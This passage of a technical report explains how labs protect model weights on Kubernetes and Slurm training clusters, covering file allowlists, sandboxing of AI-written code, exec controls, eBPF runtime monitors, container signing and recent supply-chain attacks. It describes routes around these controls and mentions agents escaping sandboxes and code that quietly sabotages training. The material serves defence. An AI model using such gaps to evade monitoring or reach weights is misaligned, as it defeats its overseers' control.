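The node can check individual files too. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can hash a file before a program uses it. In measurement mode, the kernel records the hash. In appraisal mode, it checks the file against a stored hash or signature and blocks access if the check fails. fapolicyd compares files with a list of trusted ones.

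These tools work well for compiled programs. If an attacker copies a file-transfer tool into the container and tries to start it, the kernel can refuse because the tool isn't on the list. But a training job needs Python. When the job runs `python /shared/finetune.py`, the kernel finds the Python interpreter on the list and starts it. Python then opens the script the way it would open a text file, so Linux has started only an approved program, even though the script determines everything that program does.

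Administrators can extend the check to files that Python reads. IMA can appraise files as programs open them, but by default it doesn't distinguish the ones Python will run as code. Requiring signatures on every file would mean signing datasets, logs and checkpoints that change constantly, but if their directories are exempt, someone can put unsigned scripts there. Fapolicyd can block untrusted files that appear to be Python scripts, but Python and the shell can also run code from a command-line argument, a network connection or a string in memory, where there is no file to check.

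Newer Linux kernels let an interpreter check whether a script would be allowed to run as a program. This helps only if the interpreter does the check, and it doesn't cover code that a permitted script builds in memory. Python's audit hooks can log or block events such as compiling code, but malicious code in the same process can bypass them.

File-level control is still useful on nodes that run a fixed set of system programs, and it makes an attacker's work harder on GPU nodes. But it conflicts with run-time compilation, because each newly compiled library has a hash that no one has approved. An administrator has to exempt the cache directory or have the lab compile everything in advance. For training code, controlling what Python can read and what the job's account can reach is more effective.

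### Running code written by AI agents

Some training jobs run unreviewed code by design. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a model writes a program, and the training system runs it to calculate a reward. A training run can produce many programs, and waiting for someone to approve each one would stop the training.

These programs should run in separate sandbox Pods, where an admission rule can check the Pod's restrictions instead of its code. The rule can require a runtime with stronger isolation, forbid storage mounts and turn off the service account token. Network rules can block all connections except the one to the training system. Guo and Tomlinson say sandboxes are widely used for agents' code but warn that an attacker may escape from a container or virtual machine into the host or neighboring memory. Sandboxes should therefore run on nodes that never load valuable weights.

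Code can also get in through the results an agent's program returns. Ray workers exchange Python objects using pickle, so if the program ran as a worker in the training job's own Ray cluster, it could return an object that runs code in the trainer. The sandbox should return plain text or JSON of limited size, and the trainer should treat it as untrusted data.

An AI research agent edits training code and may need GPUs and checkpoints to test its changes. A lab can give the agent its own account and make it submit code through the same builder as human researchers, so that every job has a known code digest. Experiments on small or public models could run without review, but a job that needs valuable weights would wait for a person to approve the code. If the agent works in a notebook or another interactive session, it can write and run new code without submitting a job, so the session's account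 should not have access to those weights.

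## What can change after a job has been admitted?

The API server checks a Pod's specification once, before storing it, but a training run can last for weeks. In that time, a researcher may open a shell in the container, a program may download another program, or the lab may stop trusting the key that signed the image. Only some of these changes reach the API server as new requests, which a rule can refuse:

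| Change | Request that admission receives | What a rule can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Someone runs a command in the container | CONNECT on `pods/exec` | The user and the first command |
| Someone adds a debugging container | UPDATE on `pods/ephemeralcontainers` | The whole Pod |
| Someone changes the Pod's image or labels | UPDATE on `pods` | The Pod before and after |
| Someone changes its CPU or memory | UPDATE on `pods/resize` | The Pod before and after |
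| Someone edits a ConfigMap that the job mounts | UPDATE on the ConfigMap | The ConfigMap, but not which jobs use it |
| A program writes a file and runs it | None | Nothing |
| Someone sends a command straight to the node | None | Nothing |
| The lab tightens a rule or revokes a signer | None for the running Pod | Nothing |

### Commands and debugging containers

With `kubectl exec`, a researcher can start a shell or an interactive Python session inside the signed `train` image, under the `finetune-runner` account. The simplest control is a rule on who may connect:

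```yaml
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CONNECT"]
      resources: ["pods/exec", "pods/attach", "pods/portforward",
                  "pods/proxy", "services/proxy"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      request.namespace != 'finetuning' ||
      'finetuning-debug' in request.userInfo.groups
    message: "Request debugging access to this namespace first."
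```

The last three resources carry network connections to servers inside a job, such as a notebook. Cloud Custodian's *Denying Pod Exec or Attach* shows a similar rule based on groups. The request includes the command but not the Pod's details, so a rule that depends on those details has to look them up. An example in Kyverno's *All Policies* fetches the Pod's labels and refuses the command if one of them is `exec=false`.

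An existing exec webhook may not restrict researchers. *Webhooks*, from the notebook platform Jupyter K8s, describes one that limits only the platform's own controller and lets every other user through. It also fails open, so requests are allowed if the webhook can't be reached.

Ephemeral (debugging) containers are easier to check. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-277* (2019), admission controllers receive the entire Pod, including the new container's image and privileges. Kubernetes doesn't let anyone remove the container from the Pod's record afterward, so an audit can find every Pod that had one.

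A signed debugging image can still expose the job's data. Čermák (2026) warns in *Preventing containers from sharing the PID namespace with Kubewarden* that containers sharing a process list may reach each other's file systems. An ephemeral debugging container can join the training container's process list, so a lab should refuse ephemeral containers in Pods that hold valuable weights.

### Changes that admission never sees

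Someone with permission to contact the kubelet can run commands in containers without going through admission. According to the Kubernetes project, these requests also don't appear in the Kubernetes audit log, and `get` permission on `nodes/proxy`, although it looks read-only, is enough to run commands in any container on the node. Administrators should grant narrower permissions and limit which machines can connect to the kubelet's port.

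Admission also can't see files that a job creates. This setting at least prevents a job from altering the software in its image:

```yaml
securityContext:
  readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
```

The restricted Pod Security Standard doesn't require a read-only root filesystem, so a lab needs its own rule to enforce one. The setting protects the installed copy of PyTorch but doesn't stop new code from running. Training programs still need somewhere to write temporary files and compiled kernels, usually a scratch volume, and Python can run a script from there.

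### Why researchers need access to running jobs

Many faults appear only at full scale. GPUs in a large run repeatedly wait for each other to exchange results, so one stuck process can hang thousands of GPUs without an error message. To find it, a researcher may need to see which function each process is in. They may need similar information to diagnose out-of-memory errors and slowdowns.

Small delays also waste GPU time. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SysOM-AI* that if one process loses 0.3 milliseconds in every 100-millisecond step, a 1,000-GPU job wastes over 70 GPU-hours a day. In one case at Alibaba, an operator attached a profiler and spent two days investigating the wrong cause. The actual cause was a network card whose interrupts ran on the same processor core as the communication software.

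A lab that bans exec without offering another way to diagnose these faults will probably grant many exceptions. Continuous monitoring can remove much of the need for exec. SysOM-AI collects function names, GPU timings and communication events from every node. Over six months, it helped Alibaba diagnose 94 confirmed problems, and the median diagnosis time fell from days to about 10 minutes. It also catches intermittent faults that disappear before anyone can attach a profiler. *Mycroft* (2025) describes a ByteDance system for tracing faults in GPU communication.

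### Alternatives to a ban on interactive access

Monitoring won't explain every fault, so some researchers will still need a shell. Box, a file-storage company, let its developers in and then replaced the Pods they had touched. Kubernetes' *Using Admission Controllers to Detect Container Drift at Runtime* (2021) describes how this works:

1. A webhook receives each exec or attach request and always allows it.
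2. A controller labels the Pod with the user's name, the time and a time limit, which is shorter on production clusters.
3. When the limit expires, the controller evicts the Pod. A developer can ask for more time, and the system records who asked.

Evicting a Pod discards changes to its containers and scratch space, but not changes to shared storage. Eviction suits a web service, where other copies take over. In a 2,000-Pod training run, evicting one Pod usually forces the whole run back to its last checkpoint, so a lab should evict just after the run saves a checkpoint.

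Box used eviction to stop altered containers from lingering in production, but eviction doesn't protect secrets, because a researcher with an hour's access can copy a model first. For namespaces with valuable weights, a second person should approve access beforehand. The lab's login system could then add the researcher to `finetuning-debug` for an hour. The API server checks an exec request only when the session opens, so the session can outlast the approval unless something closes it.

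Box's engineers found that once a developer opened a shell, the webhook no longer received the commands typed in it. The Kubernetes audit log doesn't record those commands either. A separate relay between the researcher and the cluster therefore handles the recording. It can store everything the researcher types and sees, and end the session on time.

Researchers can often debug a copy of the Pod instead. Kubernetes' *Debug Running Pods* explains how `kubectl debug` copies a Pod with a different command or image. The copy is a new Pod, so it goes through every admission rule. It keeps the original's service account, so the rule that ties `finetune-runner` to one image and command would block a copy that starts a shell. The researcher would have to submit the copy under an account that can't read the base model and replace the model's weights with random ones of the same size. This works for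 most memory errors and many hangs, but not for faults that depend on the trained weights or appear only when the job runs on 2,000 nodes.

### Falco, Tetragon and Runtime Enforcer

Tools that run on the node can monitor activity inside a container. Most of them use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, restricted programs inside the kernel when events occur, such as a program starting or a process opening a file. These tools detect a new process however it was started, including by a command sent straight to the kubelet.

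Falco compares these events with rules and raises alerts. *FedMon* (2025) notes that Tetragon, unlike Falco, can also block actions. For example, it can block programs launched from `/tmp`, where attackers often put downloaded tools. Isovalent, the company that created Tetragon, says the tool observes every program execution, including those that begin with `kubectl exec`. It won't record each line that someone types into a Python session, because those lines don't start a new program.

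Runtime Enforcer, from the Kubewarden project, builds a list of permitted programs by recording which ones a workload runs during a learn phase. In the monitor phase, it reports any program that isn't on the list, and in the protect phase, it blocks the program (Čermák and Krug, 2026, *Kubewarden is expanding into runtime security*). Runtime Enforcer was still in beta in November 2026.

An example from that month uses PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that let attackers run code in the PHP interpreter behind many websites. In *PHP2Shell*, Čermák (2026) runs a PHP web server, has Runtime Enforcer learn a list of nine programs for it, and then deploys a deliberately vulnerable page that can either start a shell command or run PHP code directly. When Runtime Enforcer enforces the list, PHP can't launch a shell or the download tool `curl`. But Čermák states that Runtime Enforcer doesn't fix the flaws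 and can't stop code that runs inside the PHP process itself.

On a training cluster, the list has the same weakness as the file allowlists described earlier, because it has to include Python. It can stop an attacker who relies on ordinary command-line tools, but not one who writes a few lines of Python.

Learning also has practical problems on a training cluster:

- SUSE's *Runtime Enforcer phases* explains that it sees only programs that start after its agent does. For a run already in progress, the list will be incomplete.
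- Development documentation for version 0.9, in SUSE's *Known limitations*, says that learning stops at 100 programs per workload. Compiling GPU kernels during a run can add compilers and linkers to the list.
- A program that runs once a week, perhaps to upload a final checkpoint, may not appear during the learn phase. Blocking it could crash the run at the end.

Runtime Enforcer 0.11 can draft a list of permitted programs from an image without running it, which helps when the lab rebuilds images often. Castelli (2026), in *Runtime Enforcer 0.11 Release*, warns that the draft permits every program in the image and needs trimming. The web server image `nginx:1.27` contains 504 programs, and a container usually runs only a few. The same tool can compare an existing list with a new image and fail the build if a permitted program has disappeared. The list contains file paths, so a read-only root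 file system helps by preventing someone from replacing a permitted program with another at the same path.

### What monitoring costs on GPU nodes

In *Comparative Analysis of eBPF-Based Runtime Security Monitoring Tools*, Syairozi and Arizal tested Falco, Tetragon and Tracee against three simulated attacks, repeating each one 20 times. All three tools detected every attack without false alarms, usually in a little over a second.

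| Tool | Processor use when idle | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Falco | 0.43 of a core | 397 MB |
| Tetragon | Under 0.01 of a core | 635 MB |
| Tracee | 0.09 of a core | 573 MB |

These tests used three small virtual machines without GPUs, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence of how often they would occur on a busy research cluster. Isovalent reports that tracking every program that starts added less than 2% overhead in its own benchmark.

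Blocking adds little delay per event. In *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), a check on each opened file took 240 nanoseconds with one rule and 295 with 20. A data loader that opens 10,000 files a second would use about 0.3% of one core for these checks.

The best evidence from real training comes from performance monitors. Zheng and colleagues measured under 0.4% overhead for SysOM-AI, which also uses eBPF and runs on over 80,000 GPUs. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports under 2% for a tracing system at Tencent on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, compared with 5% to 30% for detailed profilers. Both systems collect far more from the training program than a security tool needs, so a well-configured security monitor should add no more overhead. Even when average overhead is low, though, one slowed process can delay the whole run. The lab should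 keep the monitor off the processor cores that handle GPU communication, to avoid the kind of interference that Alibaba found.

People also have to review the events these tools report. Cisco, which owns Isovalent, counted 130,000 to 160,000 events a day from Tetragon and a related network monitor on a cluster with four GPU machines. That cluster served models rather than training them, and the number could be very different on a training cluster. Either way, a lab with thousands of nodes needs rules to select the few events that require a person's attention. According to *eACGM* (2025), general eBPF tracing tools also don't capture GPU usage or communication between GPUs, so they are unlikely to detect code that quietly sabotages training.

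### Checking running jobs against current rules

The audit scans described earlier can find running jobs whose signer the lab has since revoked, if they repeat the signature check instead of reusing a cached result. A simpler method is to read the digest of each running container from its Pod's status and compare it with the current list of approved digests. Google re-checks its running jobs daily.

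Specification checks can't detect what someone did inside the container. An exec request leaves no object to scan, and Kyverno's example rule turns off background scanning. The lab has to combine the digest comparison with exec records and the node monitor's events. A job could then count as unmodified only if its digest is still approved, no one has opened a session in it and no unexpected program has run.

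### When to stop an expensive run

Stopping a run costs little compared with the value of a frontier model. Suppose a run on 16,000 GPUs saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes 15 minutes to restart. Stopping it loses an average of 15 minutes of work plus the restart time, or 8,000 GPU-hours in total, which is $24,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. But if the lab has revoked the image's signer, the run can't restart until someone has built, checked and signed a replacement, and each hour of waiting costs another $48,000.

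The response should depend on what the lab finds. If the lab has only tightened a rule, an alert is enough, and the team can switch to a compliant image at the next planned restart. If a signing key has leaked, the lab should first check whether the running image's digest came from the official build. If it did, the team can re-sign the image and let the job continue.

When there is evidence of an attack in progress, the time available to respond depends on the model's size. Copying the two-terabyte model from the first section takes about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, while copying a 16-gigabyte model takes about 13 seconds. An on-call engineer might have time to stop the first theft but not the second. For jobs with valuable weights, the monitor should therefore cut outside connections automatically but keep the connections between GPUs and to checkpoint storage, so the run can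 continue while the engineer takes a few minutes to decide whether to kill it. If the attacker could also send data out through checkpoint storage, or may be tampering with the training itself, the engineer should stop the run and treat recent checkpoints as suspect.

Killing a Pod automatically is reasonable for small experiments and sandboxes, where a false alarm does little harm. On large runs, blocking one forbidden program is usually better than killing the Pod, but even this can crash a training script that doesn't handle the failure. A lab should try each blocking rule in monitor mode through at least one complete run, including start-up, checkpointing and recovery from a failed node.

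## How is this done on Slurm and other supercomputing clusters?

A Slurm user submits a shell script, and Slurm runs it under the user's own Unix account on the nodes it assigns. Slurm has no API server with an admission step. The script can start a container but doesn't have to, and the user's home directory is usually available on every node. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024) notes that supercomputer users regularly modify and recompile their own software, so unreviewed code is normal.

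Here is the fine-tuning job as a Slurm script:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
#SBATCH --job-name=finetune-42
#SBATCH --partition=finetuning
#SBATCH --nodes=1
#SBATCH --gpus-per-node=8

srun --container-image=registry.lab.example#train:stable \
     --container-mounts=/shared:/shared,/models:/models \
     python /shared/finetune.py --checkpoint /models/base
```

A partition is a named group of nodes. The `srun` command starts a program, which Slurm calls a job step, on those nodes. The two container options come from Pyxis, an NVIDIA plugin.

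The Kubernetes version of this job ran under `finetune-runner`. This one runs as the researcher, so the researcher's own account needs read access to `/models/base`. The researcher could delete the two container options and run the same Python script directly on the node, with the same access to the model. If the login nodes mount the same storage, the researcher could copy the model without submitting a job. Checking the image's signature does little to protect the weights until the lab changes who can read them.

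### Where Slurm can check a job

| Place | What it can see | Who can avoid it | Result of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cli_filter` plugin, inside the submission command | All options and the environment | Any user | The command stops |
| Job-submission plugin, on the controller | User, options and the batch script's text | Slurm administrators | The controller refuses the job |
| `PrologSlurmctld` script, on the controller | User, partition and comment, but no image or command | Slurm administrators | Slurm requeues a batch job or cancels an interactive one |
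| `Prolog` script, on the node as root | User, partition and comment, but no image or command | Anyone with root on the node | Slurm takes the node out of service and requeues the job |
| SPANK plugin, on the node | Each step's program, arguments and environment | Anyone with root on the node | Depends on the function that fails |
| Container launcher | The image | Anyone who runs the program without it | The container doesn't start |

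The job-submission plugin is Slurm's closest equivalent to Kubernetes admission. According to *Job Submit Plugin API* by SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, the controller calls the plugin no matter which command submits the job. The plugin, usually a Lua script, can change the job or refuse it with an error message. It receives environment variables only from `sbatch`, the command for batch scripts, not from `salloc` or `srun`.

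Like a Kubernetes webhook, the plugin receives the path `/shared/finetune.py` but not the file's contents. TensorWave's *Job Submission Lua Plugin* describes a cloud service whose controller can't read the shared home directories, so a plugin there can't open files stored in them. The plugin also doesn't run again for each step inside a job. It could search the job script for approved `srun` lines, but a shell script can start programs in too many other ways for this to be reliable.

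The plugin also has to be fast. The controller runs one copy of the Lua script at a time and holds internal locks while the script runs, which blocks most of the controller's other work. If each check spent half a second contacting a registry, 1,000 submissions would block that work for more than eight minutes. The script should instead look up digests in a stored list of approved images, as a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can.

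If someone breaks the script while the controller is running, Slurm keeps using the last version that worked. A failed update can therefore leave old rules in force without stopping any jobs. On TensorWave's service, a script that fails to load may do nothing, so jobs go through unchecked. Scheduled trial jobs would catch both problems. They should use a harmless program, because Slurm has no exact equivalent of the Kubernetes dry run.

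Users can also change a job after submitting it, and the controller checks these changes by calling a second function in the plugin. A lab that leaves this function empty lets users submit an acceptable job and then alter it. Copying the submission rule into this function is also a mistake, because a change request contains only the fields being changed. TensorWave's sample requires eight GPUs in both functions, so it would refuse a request that changes only the time limit.

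SchedMD's *cli_filter Plugin API* describes a plugin that runs inside the submission command. The plugin can do slow checks without delaying the controller, but SchedMD warns against relying on it for security because a user can disable it by supplying a different configuration file. It is still a good way to tell researchers about mistakes early.

### Prolog scripts and SPANK plugins

A prolog is a script that Slurm runs before a job or step. The one called `Prolog` runs on the compute node, usually as root. By default, it runs when the job's first step reaches that node, but administrators can make it run as soon as Slurm assigns the node. SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide* lists the variables these scripts receive, and none contains the image or the command. The job-submission plugin could write an image name into the job's comment for the prolog to check, but the user's script could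 still start a different image.

Refusing a job by making `Prolog` fail also drains the node, meaning Slurm stops scheduling jobs there, and puts the job back in the queue on hold. Each bad job could take another node out of service until an administrator restores it. TensorWave's *custom prolog and epilog scripts* warns that a buggy script can bring down the whole cluster this way. `PrologSlurmctld` is better for refusing jobs because its failure doesn't drain a node. Slurm's `TaskProlog` can cancel a single task, but it runs as the user and with the user's environment, so a security check shouldn't depend on it.

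SPANK plugins change how Slurm launches a job. The manual page *SPANK(8) Slurm Plug-in Architecture for Node and job (K)control* explains that `srun` loads them on the user's side and `slurmstepd`, the program that manages each step, loads them on the node. A user may be able to avoid the user-side part but can't replace the node part without root access. The node part can inspect a step's program and arguments and stop the step. However, if the program is a shell or Python, the plugin doesn't detect what that program runs next.

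Administrators have to mark such a plugin as required, or Slurm can launch the job even if the plugin fails. According to Debian's *spank.7*, Slurm drains the node if a required plugin fails in its job-prolog function, so the plugin should refuse jobs in a function that runs later.

All these node checks depend on keeping users from becoming root. NIST warns that Unix file permissions and the operating system are often the only barriers between users. Depending on the configuration, root on one compute node can amount to root on the whole system. Many Slurm clusters also authenticate users with MUNGE, a service that relies on one secret key shared by every node. Someone who steals the key from one node can submit jobs as any user.

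### Which container tools check signatures

Apptainer, formerly Singularity, stores an image in one file that also holds its signatures. `apptainer verify` checks them, but `apptainer run` doesn't by default. The verify command can fetch an unfamiliar signer's public key from a key server, so a valid result doesn't show that the lab trusts the signer. For that, an administrator can turn on Apptainer's execution control list:

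```toml
activated = true

[[execgroup]]
  tagname = "training"
  mode = "whitelist"
  dirpath = "/images/approved"
  keyfp = ["FINGERPRINT-OF-THE-BUILD-KEY"]
```

Apptainer then runs an image file only if it is in that directory and is signed with that key. The list doesn't cover other formats, such as an unpacked directory, so the administrator has to turn those off separately.

The list also applies only to the administrator's copy of Apptainer. Since version 1.1, the default installation has used unprivileged user namespaces, a Linux feature that lets ordinary users create containers. Where these are enabled, a researcher can install another copy without the list. To prevent this, administrators can install the setuid version, which starts with root privileges, and turn off unprivileged user namespaces. But Enroot, Charliecloud and Podman's rootless mode need them.

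| Tool | Can it check signatures? | Does it check by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Apptainer | Yes, with `verify` or the execution control list | No |
| Enroot and Pyxis | No | No |
| Podman | Yes, when it pulls an image | No, the standard policy accepts any image |
| Charliecloud | No | No |

Pyxis passes the image name to Enroot, which downloads the image and starts the container without root privileges. Podman can require ordinary or Sigstore signatures for each registry, though some Linux distributions ship stricter rules for their own images. Users running Podman in rootless mode can replace the system's policy with their own. Charliecloud is a small container tool from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

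Enroot converts a registry image into a SquashFS file, a compressed file system, and Apptainer converts it into its own format. The new file has a different hash, so the registry signature no longer covers it. A lab should use a trusted machine to verify the original image, convert it, and sign the result or record its hash. Researchers should not be able to write to the directory that holds the converted files.

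Apptainer has had defects in these checks too. In versions 3.0 through 3.5 of Singularity, the execution control list compared the expected key with a label inside the file and didn't check the signature itself (CVE-2020-13845). Version 3.6.0 fixed this. The setuid version has a different risk, because it has the kernel mount file systems that users supply. Users could exploit a kernel flaw this way (CVE-2023-30549), and Apptainer 1.1.8 blocked the affected format by default. A later defect, CVE-2025-65105, let a container disable some of the security restrictions a user had requested. Version 1.4.5 fixed it, so a lab should run that version or a newer one.

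### What the fine-tuning job would have to give up

Suppose the lab verifies the `train` image before every launch. The check protects the base model only if the researcher's own account can't do any of the following:

- read the weights from a login node or a compute node
- submit jobs directly to the `finetuning` partition, including interactive ones
- choose the batch script, the command or the mounted directories
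- log in to the job's nodes or add steps to the job
- change the job after the check

Few Slurm users would accept these limits for all their work, but a lab can apply them only to jobs that need valuable weights. The simplest way is probably a small submission service that runs as `finetune-runner`. The researcher sends it an image digest and a few training settings. The service checks the image's signature and provenance, inserts the settings into a fixed script and submits the job under its own account:

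```bash
srun --container-image=/images/approved/train-4be1c7.sqsh \
     --container-readonly --no-container-mount-home \
     --container-mounts=/models/base:/models/base:ro,/runs/42:/out \
     python /app/finetune.py --checkpoint /models/base --output /out
```

The script is now inside the image, and the job can't modify the image or the base model. File permissions let `finetune-runner`, but not the researcher, read the weights, and the partition accepts jobs only from `finetune-runner`. Since the job belongs to that account, the researcher can't alter it or add a step. The output directory needs the same protection as the base model, because a fine-tuned copy is equally worth stealing.

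Leaving the user's home directory unmounted removes another way for unsigned code to run. Apptainer normally mounts it, and Python may then load packages from there ahead of those in the image. A job using a signed image could therefore run a researcher's private version of PyTorch.

The service also has to treat the training settings as data, because a setting pasted unchecked into the shell script could run a command. It should accept only a fixed set of names and values, or pass the settings in a file that the reviewed code reads.

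### When Slurm runs inside Kubernetes

SchedMD's Slinky project connects Slurm and Kubernetes. In one arrangement, Slurm's own programs run in Pods. Lulla's *How-To Add Prolog and Epilog Scripts on Crusoe Managed Slurm* describes a cloud service where each Slurm worker node is a Pod on a GPU virtual machine.

The Kubernetes API server checks that worker Pod when someone creates it. Researchers then submit jobs to Slurm, which starts them as processes inside the existing Pod, so the API server never receives their scripts or container images. A cluster could require signatures on every Pod and still run any code a researcher submits with `sbatch`, so the lab needs the Slurm controls for these jobs. It should also deny the worker Pod's service account access to weights, because different users' jobs may run in the same Pod. Running Enroot inside a worker Pod can also require extra privileges,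 which weakens the Kubernetes rules on job specifications.

With Slinky's other main component, `slurm-bridge`, researchers create Pods through Kubernetes and Slurm assigns them to nodes. These Pods pass through the API server, so the usual signature and specification rules apply. Slurm receives only a placeholder job, so a job-submission plugin can't check the Pod's container. A cluster that accepts jobs through both Slurm and Kubernetes needs both sets of checks, because researchers could otherwise submit through whichever route is less strict.

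### What NIST asks for

Control CM-7(5) in NIST's general catalog of security controls, as reproduced in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, calls for blocking all software except what an organization has authorized. NIST's overlay for supercomputers, which adapts the catalog, relaxes this control. The public draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) says that a list of authorized software may be impractical where users develop or compile their own, because administrators would have to update the list continuously.

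The draft also limits its integrity control to system software and excludes programs that users install. Instead, it recommends running users' software without special privileges and isolating it from the storage and management systems. It doesn't call for signed jobs or signed container images. NIST published the final overlay in May 2026, and Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) say it adapts 60 controls, the same number as the draft.

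This is sensible advice for a university supercomputer, where hundreds of groups bring their own programs. It is less suitable for a partition that holds an AI company's best model, because isolating users from each other doesn't stop a job from copying weights it is allowed to read. The draft ties its exception to the system's mission, so a lab could keep the stricter control for that partition and relax it elsewhere.

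NIST's 2024 guide warns that containers can hide vulnerable software from auditing tools and suggests training users to build programs in the supercomputer's standard environment. It notes that many container tools can attest that an image came from a trusted provider, but it doesn't require anyone to use this feature.

The July 2026 draft on AI data centers applies more closely to training clusters. Guo and Tomlinson recommend continuous authorization for every user, application and workflow. They also recommend that a person give final approval before a model goes into production. However, the draft has no recommendation to sign jobs or images, or to have a second person approve the code that trains a model.

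## What does a valid signature fail to rule out?

Suppose the `train` image passes every check described so far. Its signature is valid, its provenance names the right builder and a commit on `main`, and the node runs exactly the digest that the webhook approved. The image can still contain hostile code for any of these reasons:

- An attacker controlled the builder while it made the image.
- An attacker used a signing identity that belongs to the lab.
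- The build downloaded a poisoned dependency.
- Someone with permission to change the source wrote harmful code, and it passed review.

Most of the recent examples come from npm, the JavaScript registry, where a worm called Shai-Hulud has spread in waves since September 2025. The worm steals passwords and tokens from machines that install an infected package, then uses them to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages. GitGuardian counted 754 infected packages by November 26, 2025. Training images contain mostly Python, but a wave in May 2026 also reached PyPI, the Python registry, and infected the official JavaScript client of the AI company Mistral.

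### A compromised builder

In 2020, attackers inside SolarWinds' build system swapped a source file each time the system compiled Orion, the company's network monitoring product. SolarWinds' engineers saw clean source code, and the company signed the infected software, so it would have passed a signature check. About 18,000 customers installed it. The security company FireEye discovered the attack that December, almost nine months after the first infected update, while investigating a break-in on its own network.

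Attackers reached the build process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, from outside in May 2026. TanStack's *Postmortem* describes the attack:

1. An outsider proposed a change to the code. One of TanStack's workflows measured how proposed changes affected file sizes, and it ran the outsider's code without waiting for anyone's approval.
2. That code put altered files in a cache that the project's release builds also used.
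3. Eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated, harmless change. The release build loaded the altered files, which took the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes. TanStack has since restructured the first workflow, emptied its caches and pinned third-party build steps to commit hashes.

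All 84 versions had valid provenance. According to SLSA (2026), the provenance correctly listed GitHub's hosted builder, TanStack's repository, the release workflow and the `main` branch. A verifier that compared those fields with expected values would have accepted the packages. A check for reviewed source would probably have passed too, because the malicious code was never on `main` and the first build started from an ordinary contribution that a maintainer had merged.

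Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, calls this the first worm to publish npm packages with valid provenance at SLSA build level 3. SLSA disputes this and puts npm's own provenance at level 2, because the platform doesn't isolate builds from each other or from the signing identity. SLSA is right by its own definition. A verifier that required level 3 would therefore have refused the malicious packages, along with every legitimate package that had only npm's standard provenance.

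Unit 42 also blames TanStack's npm setup, which it says trusted the whole repository instead of one workflow on a protected branch. That doesn't fit the postmortem, in which both malicious runs used the expected workflow on `main`.

TanStack had followed the usual advice. Endor Labs notes that every maintainer used two-factor login and every release had signed provenance. But the project had no alerts for its own releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about half an hour after the first malicious package appeared. TanStack considers itself lucky to have learned even that soon, because the attacker's files broke the project's tests and drew attention. The same attack would work on a lab's `build.yml` if that workflow installed packages while it had permission to sign.

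### A stolen signing identity

On June 1, 2026, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish 96 malicious versions of 32 npm packages. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma: The Spreading Blight" Hits @redhat-cloud-services* explains that npm trusted a specific workflow file in Red Hat's repositories, regardless of the branch it ran on. The attacker created short-lived branches in three repositories and rewrote the workflow on each to publish the worm. No one reviewed these branches, and all 96 versions had valid provenance.

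This time, the provenance showed that the builds came from the attacker's temporary branches, so a verifier that required `main` would have refused every version. Another sign, according to Unit 42, was a main file that grew from about 200 kilobytes to 4.29 megabytes. The attack became public the same day. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), while the malicious versions were available, the company did not release the web console that uses these packages.

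Checking the branch wouldn't always help. In August, an outsider published ten malicious versions of a code generator called openapi-react-query-codegen without stealing an account. Varun Sharma's *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* (2026) explains that the project's release workflow published any proposed change that had an `npm publish` comment, without checking who wrote the comment. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten versions had valid provenance.

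That provenance named the project's real release workflow. GitHub runs a comment-triggered workflow in the context of the default branch, so the provenance would normally also name that branch and its latest commit, even though the job had fetched and run the outsider's code. A lab can avoid this by using a builder that fetches the source itself and records the commit it fetched. The lab should also never run outside code in a job that can sign.

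Long-lived signing keys are easier to steal than the temporary keys used in keyless signing. In October, The Hacker News' *GhostAction Compromises About 1,900 GitHub Accounts, Targets Over 30,000 Repositories* (2026) described a campaign that tried to extract 3,174 stored secrets. Keyless signing leaves no stored key to steal, so an attacker has to act while a build is running or take over an account that can start one.

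Someone can also take over an identity by registering an abandoned name. More than 1,500 npm packages could be hijacked through repository names that anyone could reclaim, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). GitHub now cancels links between packages and repositories if no one validates them within 48 hours. An admission rule that trusts `example-lab` by name has the same weakness if the lab gives up that name. Fulcio's certificates for GitHub builds also include numeric IDs for the repository and its owner, which a new owner of the name can't reuse, so the rule should check those too.

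### A poisoned dependency

Build tools are dependencies too. In May 2026, an attacker moved the version tags of two GitHub Actions, which are reusable build steps, to malicious code. The code read credentials from the build machine's memory and sent them to the attacker, according to The Hacker News (2026). StepSecurity found that only workflows naming a known good commit by its full hash were unaffected. GitHub disabled both repositories on May 19.

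On September 16, both repositories became accessible again with the malicious tags still in place. Zanki (2026) reported this eight days later for the security company Socket, in *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud*. About 15,000 repositories depended on one of the two Actions, according to A'râbi (2026), in *Docker Security Dispatch*. Any workflow that still used one of the tags would fetch the old malicious code without further action by the attacker.

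These Actions manage issues and comments, so few image builds would have used them. If a lab's build had used one, the lab would have signed the image as usual, and accurate provenance would have named the lab's own repository, workflow and branch. Those fields would not have shown that one build step came from an attacker.

Container images can also be poisoned dependencies. In April, attackers replaced several images of Checkmarx's KICS security scanner on Docker Hub, including the one tagged `latest`. Unit 42 also saw the TanStack malware in a Kubernetes build pipeline, where Kubernetes started the container normally and the build inside it then downloaded and ran the malicious package.

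### Harmful code from an authorized person

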